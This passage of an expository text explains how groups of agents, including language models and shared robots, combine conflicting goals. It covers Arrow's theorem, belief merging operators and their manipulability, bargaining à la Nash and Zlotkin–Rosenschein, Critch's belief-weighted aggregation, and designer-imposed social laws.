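| Agent 3 | Low bills | Clean kitchen | Quiet evenings |

Two of the three prefer a clean kitchen to quiet evenings, two prefer quiet evenings to low bills, and two prefer low bills to a clean kitchen. The majority preferences form a cycle, a possibility the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. If they vote between two of the goals and then between the winner and the third, the goal introduced last will win, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the goal.

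The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty isn't confined to majority voting. His theorem covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more goals into a group ranking without circles. It requires that the group prefer one goal to another whenever every agent does, and that the group's order of any two goals depend only on how the agents order those two. The only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which one agent's preferences always prevail.

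So a group that wants to rank its joint goals has to relax a condition or let one agent decide. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) applies the theorem to groups of language models and argues that their failure to reach a universally fair consensus results from a mathematical constraint rather than a fault in their training. The theorem doesn't prove this, because it shows only that no rule can meet all the conditions for every possible set of rankings. Agents with similar rankings may never produce a circular group ranking, so a given failure could still be due to their training.

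### How merging works

A merging operator judges whole packages of goals instead of taking the goals one by one. It gives up the requirement that the decision on each goal depend only on opinions about that goal, which is how it escapes the impossibility results. Boella and van der Torre adapt a standard set of postulates for merging operators from the computer scientists Konieczny and Pino Pérez. The main ones are:

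- The result must be free of contradiction whenever the constraints are.
- It must respect the constraints, such as a budget or a landlord's ban on dogs.
- It must not depend on wording, so replacing a goal with a logically equivalent one changes nothing.
- When the operator merges the goals of two agents, and each agent's goals respect the constraints, the result may not be compatible with one agent's goals and incompatible with the other's.

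If everyone's goals fit together, the group adopts them all. Two further postulates deal with subgroups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* illustrates them with flat owners who want to improve their building. One party wants a tennis court and a swimming pool, and the other wants the pool and a car park, so the owners should build the pool.

Many operators work by measuring distances. For each outcome that the constraints allow, the operator counts how many goals would have to change to reach the nearest outcome that an agent accepts. This count is called the Hamming distance. The operator then combines the agents' distances into one number and picks the outcome with the lowest. With *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*" as three separate goals, the pets give these distances:

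| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Dog only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Cat only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Neither | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The contradictory majority decision would have had a total of only 3, but the constraints rule it out. The other three outcomes tie, and each is what one of the housemates originally wanted. Merging has removed the contradiction but hasn't settled which pets to get.

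Duddy and Piggins, whose criticism the encyclopedia reports, object that this method counts some disagreements twice. Two agents who both want a cat but disagree about the dog must also disagree about having both. If the operator counts only disagreements about the dog and the cat, the totals become 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the house gets both pets. The result therefore depends on whether somebody listed "both" as a separate goal. The postulate about wording doesn't prevent this, because it applies only once the list of basic goals is fixed.

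Language model training has a related weakness. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit a score that predicts their choices, and train the model to give answers that score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a widely used version of this method is in effect a voting rule. With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, it ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the answer to a randomly chosen alternative.

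Near-duplicates can change this ranking. Suppose that three out of five people prefer answer A to answer B. The developers then add C, a clumsier paraphrase of B that all five people rank just below it. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A but 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B now ranks first even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The developers may not realise that they have chosen a rule for merging people's preferences into a goal for the model.

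### Four desires, several consistent results

Boella and van der Torre give an example with four agents, each with one desire. The first wants *p*, the second wants *q*, the third wants *r* if *p*, and the fourth wants not-*r* if *q*. In the shared house, one person wants a party on Saturday and another wants her mother to stay that night. The third wants loud music if there is a party, and the fourth wants no loud music if the mother is there.

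The house can't adopt all four desires, because together they call for music and for no music. Boella and van der Torre list two results that the postulates allow:

- *p*, *q*, and *r* if *p*. The party goes ahead with music while the mother is staying, and the fourth agent loses.
- *q*, *r* if *p*, and not-*r* if *q*. The mother has a quiet night, the house no longer aims to have a party, and the first agent loses.

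The postulates don't select one of these. The fairness rule doesn't help because it compares only two agents at a time, and the desires conflict only when all four are combined. Measuring distances doesn't help either. If the desires are treated as ordinary propositions and the Hamming distances are added up, four outcomes tie, and each disappoints exactly one agent. The agents would have to negotiate to choose one.

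The result also depends on the logic. In the version above, a desire for music follows from a desire for a party. Boella and van der Torre point out that a weaker logic doesn't allow this step. The four desires then count as consistent, and the postulates require the house to adopt them all. But once the guests and the mother arrived on Saturday, the house would be committed to both music and silence. A set of goals can pass a formal test of consistency and still come into conflict when the group achieves some of them.

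### Total distance or largest distance

Operators also differ in how they combine the agents' distances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three friends choosing a birthday present for an acquaintance. Two want to give her a book (*p*) and take her out to dinner (*q*), and the third wants to do neither.

| Outcome | Friend 1 | Friend 2 | Friend 3 | Total distance | Largest distance |
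|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book and dinner | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Book only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Dinner only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An operator that minimises the total distance picks both presents, which is what the majority wants. An operator that minimises the largest distance picks one present, either the book or the dinner, so that everyone is equally dissatisfied. Both results are consistent, so the friends can't choose between the operators by logic alone. They have to decide whether they care more about total dissatisfaction or about the most dissatisfied person.

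The difference grows with the size of the group. If 99 friends want both presents and one wants neither, minimising the total distance still gives both, which leaves one person at a distance of 2. Minimising the largest distance still gives only one present, so 99 people lose something they wanted because one person objects. But a very unequal result can have the same total as an equal one, as with distances of 5, 1 and 0 compared with 2, 2 and 2. Adding distances also assumes that a unit of distance matters equally to everyone, much as a sum of utilities does.

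If a question has a right answer and independent voters are each more likely than not to get it right, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. This argument for majority rule doesn't apply to goals, because there may be no right answer to a question like whether three friends should buy a book. A compromise isn't always an improvement either. None of the friends wanted to give only a dinner, and two doctors who disagree about a treatment may not be able to combine half of each therapy safely.

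Similar choices arise when language models help a group to decide. *Fair Agents* (2026) cites a comparison in which mediation by a language model could favour marginalised groups, while formal aggregation tended to favour the highest overall utility. But designers can also choose a formal rule that favours the worst-off person, as the birthday example shows, and that choice is easier to inspect in a formula than in a model's mediation.

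### Lying about one's goals

So far the agents have reported their goals honestly. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2007), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, ask when an agent can gain by lying, assuming that it knows the other agents' goals and how the operator works. An operator is strategy-proof if no agent can gain by lying.

In one example, Marie, Alain and Pierre are planning a summer holiday. They must choose between the seaside, the mountains, both or neither, and between a long and a short holiday. Marie would accept a short holiday at home, a short one in the mountains, or a long one at both the seaside and the mountains. Alain would accept a short holiday in the mountains or a long one at the seaside. Pierre would accept a short holiday at home or a long one at the seaside. The merging operator selects the holidays with the smallest total Hamming distance from the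 three people's goals.

| Outcome | Marie | Alain | Pierre | Total | Total if Marie lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, at home | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Short, mountains | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long, seaside | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Long, seaside and mountains | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The other four combinations have totals of 3 or 4. If everyone is honest, the first three outcomes tie. Marie doesn't want the long seaside holiday, so she pretends she wouldn't accept the long holiday with both destinations. That holiday wasn't going to win, but it differs from the long seaside holiday in only one respect, so her approval of it was helping the long seaside holiday. After the lie, only the two short holidays remain tied, both of which she likes.

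Whether Marie has gained depends on how one measures her satisfaction. Each agent reports only which outcomes it accepts, so Everaere and colleagues use three rough measures. An agent is satisfied under the weakest measure if it accepts at least one of the tied outcomes. Marie already did, so she gains nothing. An agent is satisfied under the strictest measure if it accepts all of them, which is true of Marie only after she lies. The third measure is the share of tied outcomes an agent accepts. Marie's share rises from two thirds to one, while the share for Alain and Pierre falls from two thirds to one half.

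The table below gives the results for the main distance-based operators. The drastic distance in the first row is 0 if the agent accepts the outcome and 1 if it doesn't, no matter how close the outcome is to one the agent would accept. The operator in the last row compares outcomes by their largest distances and breaks ties by the next largest.

| Operator | When no agent can gain by lying |
|---|---|
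| Drastic distance, combined in any way | Always, on all three measures |
| Hamming distance, smallest total | If the agent truly accepts only one outcome. On the weakest and strictest measures, also if there are only two agents and no constraints |
| Hamming distance, smallest largest distance | Only on the strictest measure, with two agents, no constraints, and an agent that accepts only one outcome |

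The fairer-looking operator is the easiest to manipulate. Everaere and colleagues explain that it favors results close to every agent's report, so a small change in one report can shift the whole result. Suppose two friends are choosing which presents to give together from a book, a dinner and concert tickets. One wants to give the book and the dinner but not the tickets, and the other wants to give nothing. If both are honest, they will give only the book or only the dinner. If the first friend pretends to want the tickets as well, every combination of one or two presents ties, including the one she really wants. The lie is risky because she might also end up giving only the tickets.

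The drastic distance prevents such tricks, but it also removes the compromise. It works much like a vote in which each agent approves as many outcomes as it likes. In the birthday example, one friend rejects giving both presents, two reject giving neither, and all three reject giving just one, so the equal compromise becomes the worst outcome. With this distance, even the operator in the last row of the table would pick both presents.

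Another remedy is to limit the lies that agents can tell. Marie pretended to accept fewer outcomes than she really did. If her friends know that she would enjoy a long holiday with both destinations, she can't deny it. An agent that can only pretend to accept more outcomes than it really does can't gain by lying under any of the distance-based operators, on any of the three measures.

Some operators select from the agents' stated goals instead of measuring distances between outcomes. Several of these are less vulnerable to lying on the weakest and strictest measures, but their results can depend on how the agents word their goals. Suppose one agent lists "a clean kitchen" and "quiet evenings" as separate goals, and another rejects quiet evenings. The operator keeps the clean kitchen because it conflicts with nothing. If the first agent had written "a clean kitchen and quiet evenings" as a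 single goal, the operator might have dropped both parts.

All of this protection depends on agents not caring how close the result comes to one they accept. Everaere and colleagues also tried a measure on which agents are happier with closer results. None of the operators they tested was strategy-proof on that measure, even with only two agents who each accepted a single outcome. They relate their results to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s, which covers rules that choose a single winner from at least three alternatives, each of which can win. Unless such a rule is a dictatorship, some agent can sometimes gain by misreporting its ranking.

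Dietrich and List have since shown why consistency and honesty are hard to combine. They prove that if no agent can ever gain by lying, the decision on each issue must depend only on what the agents report about that issue. Merging operators avoid contradictions by giving up this property. When three or more issues are logically connected, no rule can simultaneously accept all consistent opinions as input, always give a consistent result, treat the agents alike, treat any two rival positions alike, and rule out manipulation.

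This is consistent with the good results for the drastic distance, because Dietrich and List define manipulation more broadly. They count an agent as gaining if it can move the decision on any one issue towards its own view. Suppose that two housemates want a dog and a cat, two want neither, and a fifth wants only a dog. If the fifth is honest, the drastic distance produces a tie between both pets and none. If she claims to want both, both pets win, and the house is sure to get a dog. She gains nothing on the three measures that Everaere and colleagues use, because she doesn't accept a house with a cat in it, but she has still got what she wanted if she cares most about the dog.

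Dietrich and List note that whether an agent uses an opportunity to lie depends on how much it knows about the others and whether it cares about being truthful. The procedure affects how much agents know about each other. In the protocol for online games, players announced their goals publicly before negotiating, so anyone who waited to speak last would know what everyone else had asked for. Sealed reports submitted at the same time would make lying riskier. Everaere and colleagues expected lying to be a bigger problem with sophisticated artificial agents than with people, because such agents are better at computing which lie would work.

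## Bargaining between two parties over a shared objective

Two parties who bargain directly can consider how much work a goal takes and who will do it, which a merging operator does not account for. One of them may therefore accept a less attractive goal if the other does more of the work. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) shows what two software agents built by different designers could agree on in this way.

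The agents share a world and negotiate over its final state. Each agent's goal is the set of final states it would accept. In one example, a husband and wife own one car and want to get to their separate workplaces. Either could take the car if the other weren't there. They can both get to work if he drives her first, but he has to make a detour. At the weekend he wants to do carpentry in the garage and she wants to drive to a baseball game, so she clears the garage for him when she leaves. The final state they agree on is their joint goal, although each may care about only part of it.

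### Worth minus cost

Each agent puts a worth on its goal, which is the highest cost it would pay to reach it. If a deal achieves the goal, the agent's gain is:

gain = worth of the goal − expected cost of the agent's share of the work

Zlotkin and Rosenschein first measured an agent's gain against the work it would have done to reach its goal alone. By that measure, the husband would reject the detour because it makes him do more than he would without his wife, and the couple might not reach an agreement. Measuring the gain against what the goal is worth to the agent leaves room for compromise.

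In one of their examples, a table has a white block in slot 1, a black block in slot 2 and two grey blocks in slot 3. Picking up a block counts as one step of work, and so does putting one down. Agent 1 wants the white block in slot 2 but not directly on the table. Agent 2 wants the black block in slot 1, also not directly on the table. Either agent could achieve its own goal in two steps by putting its block on top of the other's. Achieving both goals takes eight steps, because the agents have to move the grey blocks into slots 1 and 2 as bases. One agent does two of the steps, picking up the white or black block and later putting it down, and the other does the remaining six.

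Suppose agent 1's goal is worth 3 to it and agent 2's goal is worth 6. The worths add up to 9 and the work costs 8, so the agents have a gain of 1 to share. They can share it by drawing lots for the two roles, with agent 1 getting the light one seven times out of eight:

- Agent 1: 3 − (7/8 × 2 + 1/8 × 6) = 3 − 2.5 = 0.5
- Agent 2: 6 − (1/8 × 2 + 7/8 × 6) = 6 − 5.5 = 0.5

These odds maximise the product of the two gains. If agent 1 gains *x*, agent 2 gains 1 − *x*, and *x*(1 − *x*) is largest when *x* is one half. The mathematician John Nash proposed this rule in 1950, with five conditions for a fair bargain:

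- Neither party does worse than it would without an agreement.
- The deal is Pareto optimal.
- If the parties' situations are symmetric, they gain equally.
- The units don't matter, so it makes no difference whether one party counts in dollars and the other in cents.
- Removing deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway doesn't change the result.

Nash proved that only the product rule meets all five, provided that the range of possible deals has no gaps or dents. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's deals may not form such a range, so they adopt the rule as reasonable without claiming that the proof always applies. In their model, the designers agree on the rule before the agents meet. They also want the agents to have equal roles in the talks. If one agent had to coordinate, the agents would first need to negotiate over which one, and that negotiation might need a coordinator too.

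The product rule divides the gain equally here but the work unequally. Agent 2 expects to do 5.5 steps and agent 1 only 2.5, because agent 2 values its goal more. Agent 2 therefore has a reason to understate its goal's worth. If it claimed a worth of 5, it would keep the whole gain, but if it claimed 4, the negotiation would fail.

### Cooperating part of the way

Now suppose agent 1 wants the white block directly on the black one, and agent 2 wants the black block directly on the white one. No state satisfies both, but the agents can toss a coin and let the winner pursue its goal. If agent 1 wins with probability *p*, the product of the expected gains is a constant times *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 1/2. The product rule therefore always selects a fair coin, even if one agent has much more to gain. If winning has a net value of 10 to one agent and 2 to the other, a fair coin gives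 them 5 and 1 on average. Letting the first agent win every time would produce a larger total, but the second would get nothing, and the model has no money to compensate it.

An agent that already has what it wants will refuse a coin toss to decide whose goal to pursue, because it does best if the negotiation fails.

Agents with conflicting goals may still have some work in common. In another example, they want to move the same block to different slots, but both also want to reverse a stack of two other blocks. Each agent's complete goal is worth 12 to it and would cost 10 to reach alone, 8 for the stack and 2 for the block. If they toss a coin at once, each expects a gain of ½ × (12 − 10) = 1. They do better by reversing the stack together, at a cost of 2 each, and only then tossing the coin:

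½ × (12 − 2 − 2) + ½ × (−2) = 3

The paper prints 4 for this deal because the calculation leaves out the loser's share of the work, but its formal definition gives 3.

Two agents may prefer such a lottery even when they could both reach their goals. In a larger example, satisfying both agents takes each of them 24 units of work on average, and each goal is worth 26, so each gains 2. They could instead do only the work they have in common, which takes 4 units each, and toss a coin to decide whose goal to complete. The winner then does another 10 units of work. The winner gains 12 and the loser loses 4, for an average gain of 4. This lottery beats the deal that satisfies both agents whenever the goals are worth less than 30 each. An efficient bargain can therefore leave one agent's goal unmet even though the two goals are compatible.

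This preference depends on the agents caring only about their average payoff. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that a designer would rather have a 51% chance of $100 than $50 for certain. Many principals would take the certain $50, especially if they could negotiate only once.

### One objective for a single machine

Sometimes two principals share a single machine, such as a couple with a household robot. They then have to agree on what it should pursue before it starts to act. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that researchers often use to answer this question. As Mongin (1994) summarises it, the theorem has two main conditions:

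- Each member of the group, and the group as a whole, ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.
- If every member is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.

The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant:

*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *b*

The first condition makes both the members and the group value a coin toss between two prospects at the average of the prospects' values. The second makes the group's evaluation depend only on each member's expected utility. Together, they imply that the formula relating the group's evaluation to the members' expected utilities must be linear.

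The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and ruling out negative ones requires a stronger version of the second condition. Like the total distance in merging, the sum ignores how evenly the members share the benefits. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the use of the theorem as a blueprint for AI systems that serve many people. It argues that even someone who accepts a weighted sum as the ideal may often do better in practice with a rule that is not utilitarian.

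A further assumption is that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, consider this rather restrictive, because everyone wants peace and prosperity but people disagree widely about how to achieve them.

### Weights that follow the better predictions

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, examined what happens when the parties have different beliefs. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one.

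If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose they instead program it to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, which is in effect a bet on the color. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

A robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights can't carry out this policy. With equal weights, it will split the cake whatever its colour, because a split scores 20 and giving it all to one person scores 15. With very unequal weights, it will give the whole cake to the same person every time. Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal policy has to do two things. It must judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs, and it must update the weights as the machine makes observations:

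new weight ∝ old weight × probability the party gave to what the machine observed

Suppose the weights start equal, and the machine observes an event to which one party had given a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3. The products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing each by their sum, 0.60, gives new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the machine then observes another event to which the parties had given the same two probabilities, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1.

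In the cake example, the equal weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob once the robot sees that the colour is red. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27 and splitting it scores 20, so she gets all of it. If each had been only 60% sure of their colour, the weights would have moved to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still have split the cake, because neither party would have wanted to bet that much on a weak opinion.

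Before the machine acts, a policy is Pareto optimal if it maximises a weighted sum of what each party expects from it. The proof uses the fact that this sum equals the expected utility in an imaginary world where a coin toss has decided which party is right about everything, including how the world works and what is worth pursuing. The starting weights are the odds of the toss. A machine in that world would treat each observation as evidence of how the coin landed, and the shifting weights are its changing estimate of the result. Critch points out that this mixes facts and values in a way that philosophers usually regard as a mistake. Alice gets more weight for predicting the colour of a cake because both parties wanted the bet, not because the prediction makes her wishes more important.

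If the parties share beliefs, they give every observation the same probability and the weights never change. Harsanyi's formula is therefore a special case of Critch's. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, hope that shared machines will become more attractive if their owners can bet on their disagreements. Two nations might then be less likely to race to build separate AI systems.

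### Agreement that rests on a mistake

Alice and Bob disagree about the cake's colour, so they can't both be right. Whatever the colour is, the bet gives them a combined utility of 30, while splitting the cake would have given them 40. Economists call this kind of agreement to bet "spurious unanimity", a term from Mongin (2016), which was written in 1997.

Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a duel. Two gentlemen each value winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5. Each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, and each thinks it is. They agree to the duel because their opposite wishes and opposite beliefs cancel out. Gilboa and colleagues argue that unanimity alone gives a society no reason to endorse such a choice. They require the group to follow its members only where the members agree on the probabilities. Under this condition, the group's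 utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its beliefs are a weighted average of theirs. With equal weights, the group would think red and green equally likely and split the cake.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) later proposed a less strict test. The parties may have different beliefs, but there must be a single belief that would justify the deal for all of them. The cake bet also fails this test, because Alice gains only if the chance of red is above two thirds and Bob gains only if it is below one third.

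Agreement on probabilities can also be misleading. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses people who agree only because each has different private information. If Alice has seen one coin toss and Bob another, they agree that there is a 50% chance the results match, but they could find out for certain by talking to each other. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who cannot settle on exact probabilities, so each holds a set of possible ones. Even if they all hold the same set, one version of the Pareto principle is incompatible with respecting everyone's tastes.

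The better approach depends on what the parties want from the machine. Two investors with different forecasts may be happy to let the better forecaster win. A couple who want their robot to look after them both have good reason to rule out bets that can leave one of them with nothing.

### The loser's reasons to reopen the deal

Even a party that wanted the bet may regret it. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested this in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* with a simulated agent on a grid that represents a frozen lake. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach one location and believed its moves always succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach another and believed each move has a 20% chance of slipping in the wrong direction.

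In a run where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for principal 2's location, then turned towards principal 1's after eight successful moves. Principal 2 had given eight successes in a row a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so principal 1's weight had grown about sixfold relative to principal 2's. In a run on slippery ice, the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had considered slipping impossible, so its weight fell permanently to zero, as happens under this rule to any principal who is certain of something that the agent's observations show to be false.

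Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing principal would expect at each point by running 100 simulations based on that principal's beliefs. Principal 2's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply, while Principal 1's collapsed at the first slip. The researchers acknowledge that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

The theorem concerns only the expected value of policies before the machine starts to act. Bob accepted the cake bet expecting 27, but once the robot reports a red cake he expects nothing, and he would gain by demanding a split. If Alice foresees that he can enforce this demand, the bet is worth no more to her than a split. Critch and Russell therefore say the benefit depends on the principals upholding their contract after the machine has settled its bets. They leave the case of principals who keep some control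 over the machine to future work. Zlotkin and Rosenschein avoid the problem by assuming that commitments are binding. Without that assumption, the parties need something like a penalty for withdrawing, or a machine that neither can switch off alone.

The parties must also know each other's beliefs. One referee, in the reviews of the paper published by the NIPS conference (2018), doubted that people could or would state their beliefs precisely enough. Another thought the method would discourage cheating, since it rewards a party for supplying a model that predicts well, but in the cake example a party can gain by lying. Suppose Alice and Bob both really think there is a 20% chance of red. If they are honest, the robot will always split the cake. If Alice claims to think the chance is 50%, she will get the whole cake when it is red and still get half when it is green. Her expectation is then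 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 20 = 22 instead of 20, while Bob's falls to 16. Critch lists honesty among the unsolved problems.

### Starting weights and people outside the bargain

The theorem determines how the weights change but not where they start. A machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto optimal, since any change in Bob's favour would cost Alice something. With their original beliefs, the starting weights lead to these policies (those that favour Bob are the mirror image):

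| Alice's starting weight | If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 to 0.82 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 0.82 to 0.95 | All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |
| Above 0.95 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

Bargaining power can decide between these policies. Critch notes that each party will compare a deal with what it could get if the talks failed, a comparison his theorem leaves out. Nash's product rule can include it by selecting the policy with the largest product of the two parties' gains over those fallbacks. If both would be left with nothing, the rule selects the first policy. If Alice could get 26 on her own and Bob nothing, the first policy gives them gains of 1 and 27, a product of 27. The second gives them 3 and 18, a product of 54, so the rule selects it. Alice gets the better deal because she has a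 better fallback, which reflects her power but may not give Bob a good reason to think the deal fair. The referee who doubted that people could state their beliefs also expected them to prefer a fair deal to a Pareto-optimal one that favours the other side. If so, Bob might reject the second policy even though it gives him 18 instead of nothing.

People who are not party to the bargain have no weight in it. Harsanyi's formula includes every member of a society, whereas Critch's includes only the principals who commission the machine. If two countries build an AI system together, a policy can be Pareto optimal for both and disastrous for a third. The mathematics extends easily to three principals, but the first two have little reason to admit another unless they care about its people or need something from it.

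## Goals and rules set by a designer or a legislator agent

A hundred robots that share the corridors of one building can't negotiate every time two of them meet, although two countries building an AI system together may have time for long talks. In the early 1990s, a Stanford project planned a building like this, with robots that members of the department would program separately. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, used it to explain why they wanted something between central control and negotiation. A single programmer controlling all the robots would have to revise the programs whenever a robot joined or left. If the robots instead settled each conflict as it arose, there might be too many to settle.

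A social law is a set of restrictions that a designer fixes in advance and every programmer obeys. For example, if all robots keep to the right of the path, no two collide head-on and none has to negotiate.

A social law also has to leave the agents enough freedom to reach their goals. A ban on all movement would prevent every collision, but no robot could reach its destination. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore call a law useful if each agent can get from any of its possible goals to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law. A stricter law makes other agents more predictable but leaves each agent with fewer moves.

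### Traffic laws for robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote several laws by hand for robots on an *n* by *n* grid. The first, for robots that can't sense one another, requires them all to follow a single loop through every point of the grid. This prevents collisions, but on a 100 by 100 grid a robot has to travel 9,999 steps to reach the point just behind it.

The second law assumes that a robot can see the points next to it. It divides the grid into large blocks separated by one-way lanes. Traffic moves right on odd rows and left on even rows, down on odd columns and up on even ones. At a junction, the first robot to arrive goes first. Inside a block, robots follow a more restricted route and sometimes wait a long time for others to clear it. On a large grid with few robots, a trip that would take *n* steps if the grid were empty takes about 3*n* units of time. The trip uses hardly any extra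 energy, because a waiting robot can switch off its engine. Each programmer still decides which places a robot should visit and in what order.

A third law drops the long wait. If restarting after a stop costs only 1.5 times as much as an ordinary step, trips take about 1.5 times as long as on an empty grid. Choosing between the second and third laws is partly a choice between saving energy and saving time. The designer makes that choice for both a robot with an urgent delivery and a robot with a low battery, though the two might disagree about it.

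### Guaranteeing a payoff of *e*

Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, applied social laws to games in which each agent chooses one action. The designer picks a number *e* and forbids some of the actions. Two definitions describe the result:

- A law is useful if every agent has an allowed action that guarantees it a payoff of at least *e*, whichever allowed actions the others choose.
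- A useful law is quasi-stable if no forbidden action would guarantee an agent more than its best allowed action does, as long as the others obey.

Both definitions judge an action by its worst result. Tennenholtz defends this with the example of contractors who have promised a client a certain result and can't risk falling short.

Take a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| An agent's payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
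|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| It defects | 5 | 1 |

If the designer sets *e* at 3, a law that forbids defection is useful, because two agents that obey it get 3 each. But it isn't quasi-stable, since an agent that defects while the other obeys gets 5. Lowering *e* slightly doesn't solve the problem. An agent whose partner is free to defect can't be sure of more than 1, so any guarantee above 1 requires the same law.

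A sanction can make the law quasi-stable. If it lowers a defector's payoff by *f*, an agent that breaks the law gets 5 − *f*, which is no better than the 3 it gets by obeying once *f* is at least 2. At exactly 2 the two payoffs are equal, so a careful designer would set *f* slightly higher.

Quasi-stability covers only what an agent would do while everyone else obeys the law. In this game, a sanction of 2 also deters defection when the other agent has already defected, because cooperating then yields 0 and defecting yields 1 − 2 = −1. With a sanction of 1.5, an agent does better by doing the opposite of what the other does, so each would prefer to be the only one who breaks the law.

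The calculation also assumes that the designer catches every defector. If it catches only one in four, an agent that cares about its average payoff will defect unless the sanction is at least 8. A sanction of 2 still deters an agent that cares only about the worst case, because in the worst case it gets caught. The designer therefore has to know how the agents reason as well as what they want.

The rule of keeping right on the road, by contrast, is quasi-stable without a sanction. If two drivers each get a payoff of 1 when they keep to the same side and 0 otherwise, the rule guarantees each of them 1, and a driver who breaks it while the other obeys gets 0. "Keep left" also meets both definitions, so the definitions don't determine which law to choose.

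A law may be more stable if it allows some choice. Suppose two firms can each invest in A, B, C or D. If both choose A or B, each earns 1. If one firm is in A, the other can earn 2 at its expense by choosing D, but would get 0 from C. If the first firm is in B, C pays 2 and D pays 0. A law that assigns each firm a particular investment fails, because the second firm knows where the first one is and can exploit it. If the law forbids only C and D, neither firm knows whether the other is in A or B, so both have reason to comply, since either C or D might pay nothing. This law works for firms that judge each option by its worst outcome, but a firm that thinks its rival probably prefers B will still be tempted by C.

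Tennenholtz also gives a stricter definition, which requires all of an agent's allowed actions to guarantee it the same payoff. Some games have no law that meets this definition, however low the designer sets *e*. In his example, one player wants to match the other's choice, while the other wants their choices to differ.

### Who chooses *e*

Boella and van der Torre interpret *e* in this model as the joint goal when they compare social laws with their own social delegation cycle. To negotiate a goal, the agents would have to agree on an *e* higher than what they expect without a norm. In the prisoner's dilemma, that is more than 1 and at most 3. But Boella and van der Torre point out that the model gives no indication of how agents would negotiate it. Tennenholtz leaves the choice of *e* to the system's designer, who might be a government or a system administrator.

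Since *e* is only a minimum, it can leave the designer a lot of discretion. Suppose one law gives two agents 4 each, and another gives the first agent 10 and the second 3. Only the first law is useful if *e* is 4, but both are if *e* is 3, so the designer can then favour the first agent without violating the definition. Boella and van der Torre also object that a single *e* can't represent an agent's power to negotiate a better deal for itself than for the others. Tennenholtz notes that each agent could have its own threshold, but somebody would then have to choose several numbers instead of one.

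A designer also needs a way to choose between laws that achieve the same *e*. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, consider minimality and simplicity. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) calls a useful law minimal if removing any of its restrictions would make it useless, and connects minimality with the idea that the rule of law should protect individual freedom.

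Minimality doesn't guarantee fairness, though. Suppose a river can absorb the waste of one factory but not of two. The designer could forbid just the first factory to discharge its waste, or just the second. Both laws would be minimal, but a different owner would bear the cost under each.

### How hard it is to find a law

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in their general model, and Tennenholtz proved the same for finding a stable law in a game between two agents. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. If a designer can allow or forbid each of 20 actions, there are about a million possible laws, and with 40 actions there are about a trillion. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* shows that, even when the agents act only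 once, finding the smallest useful law is at least as hard as an NP-complete problem, and so is finding the smallest law that guarantees that someone can be held responsible for every bad outcome.

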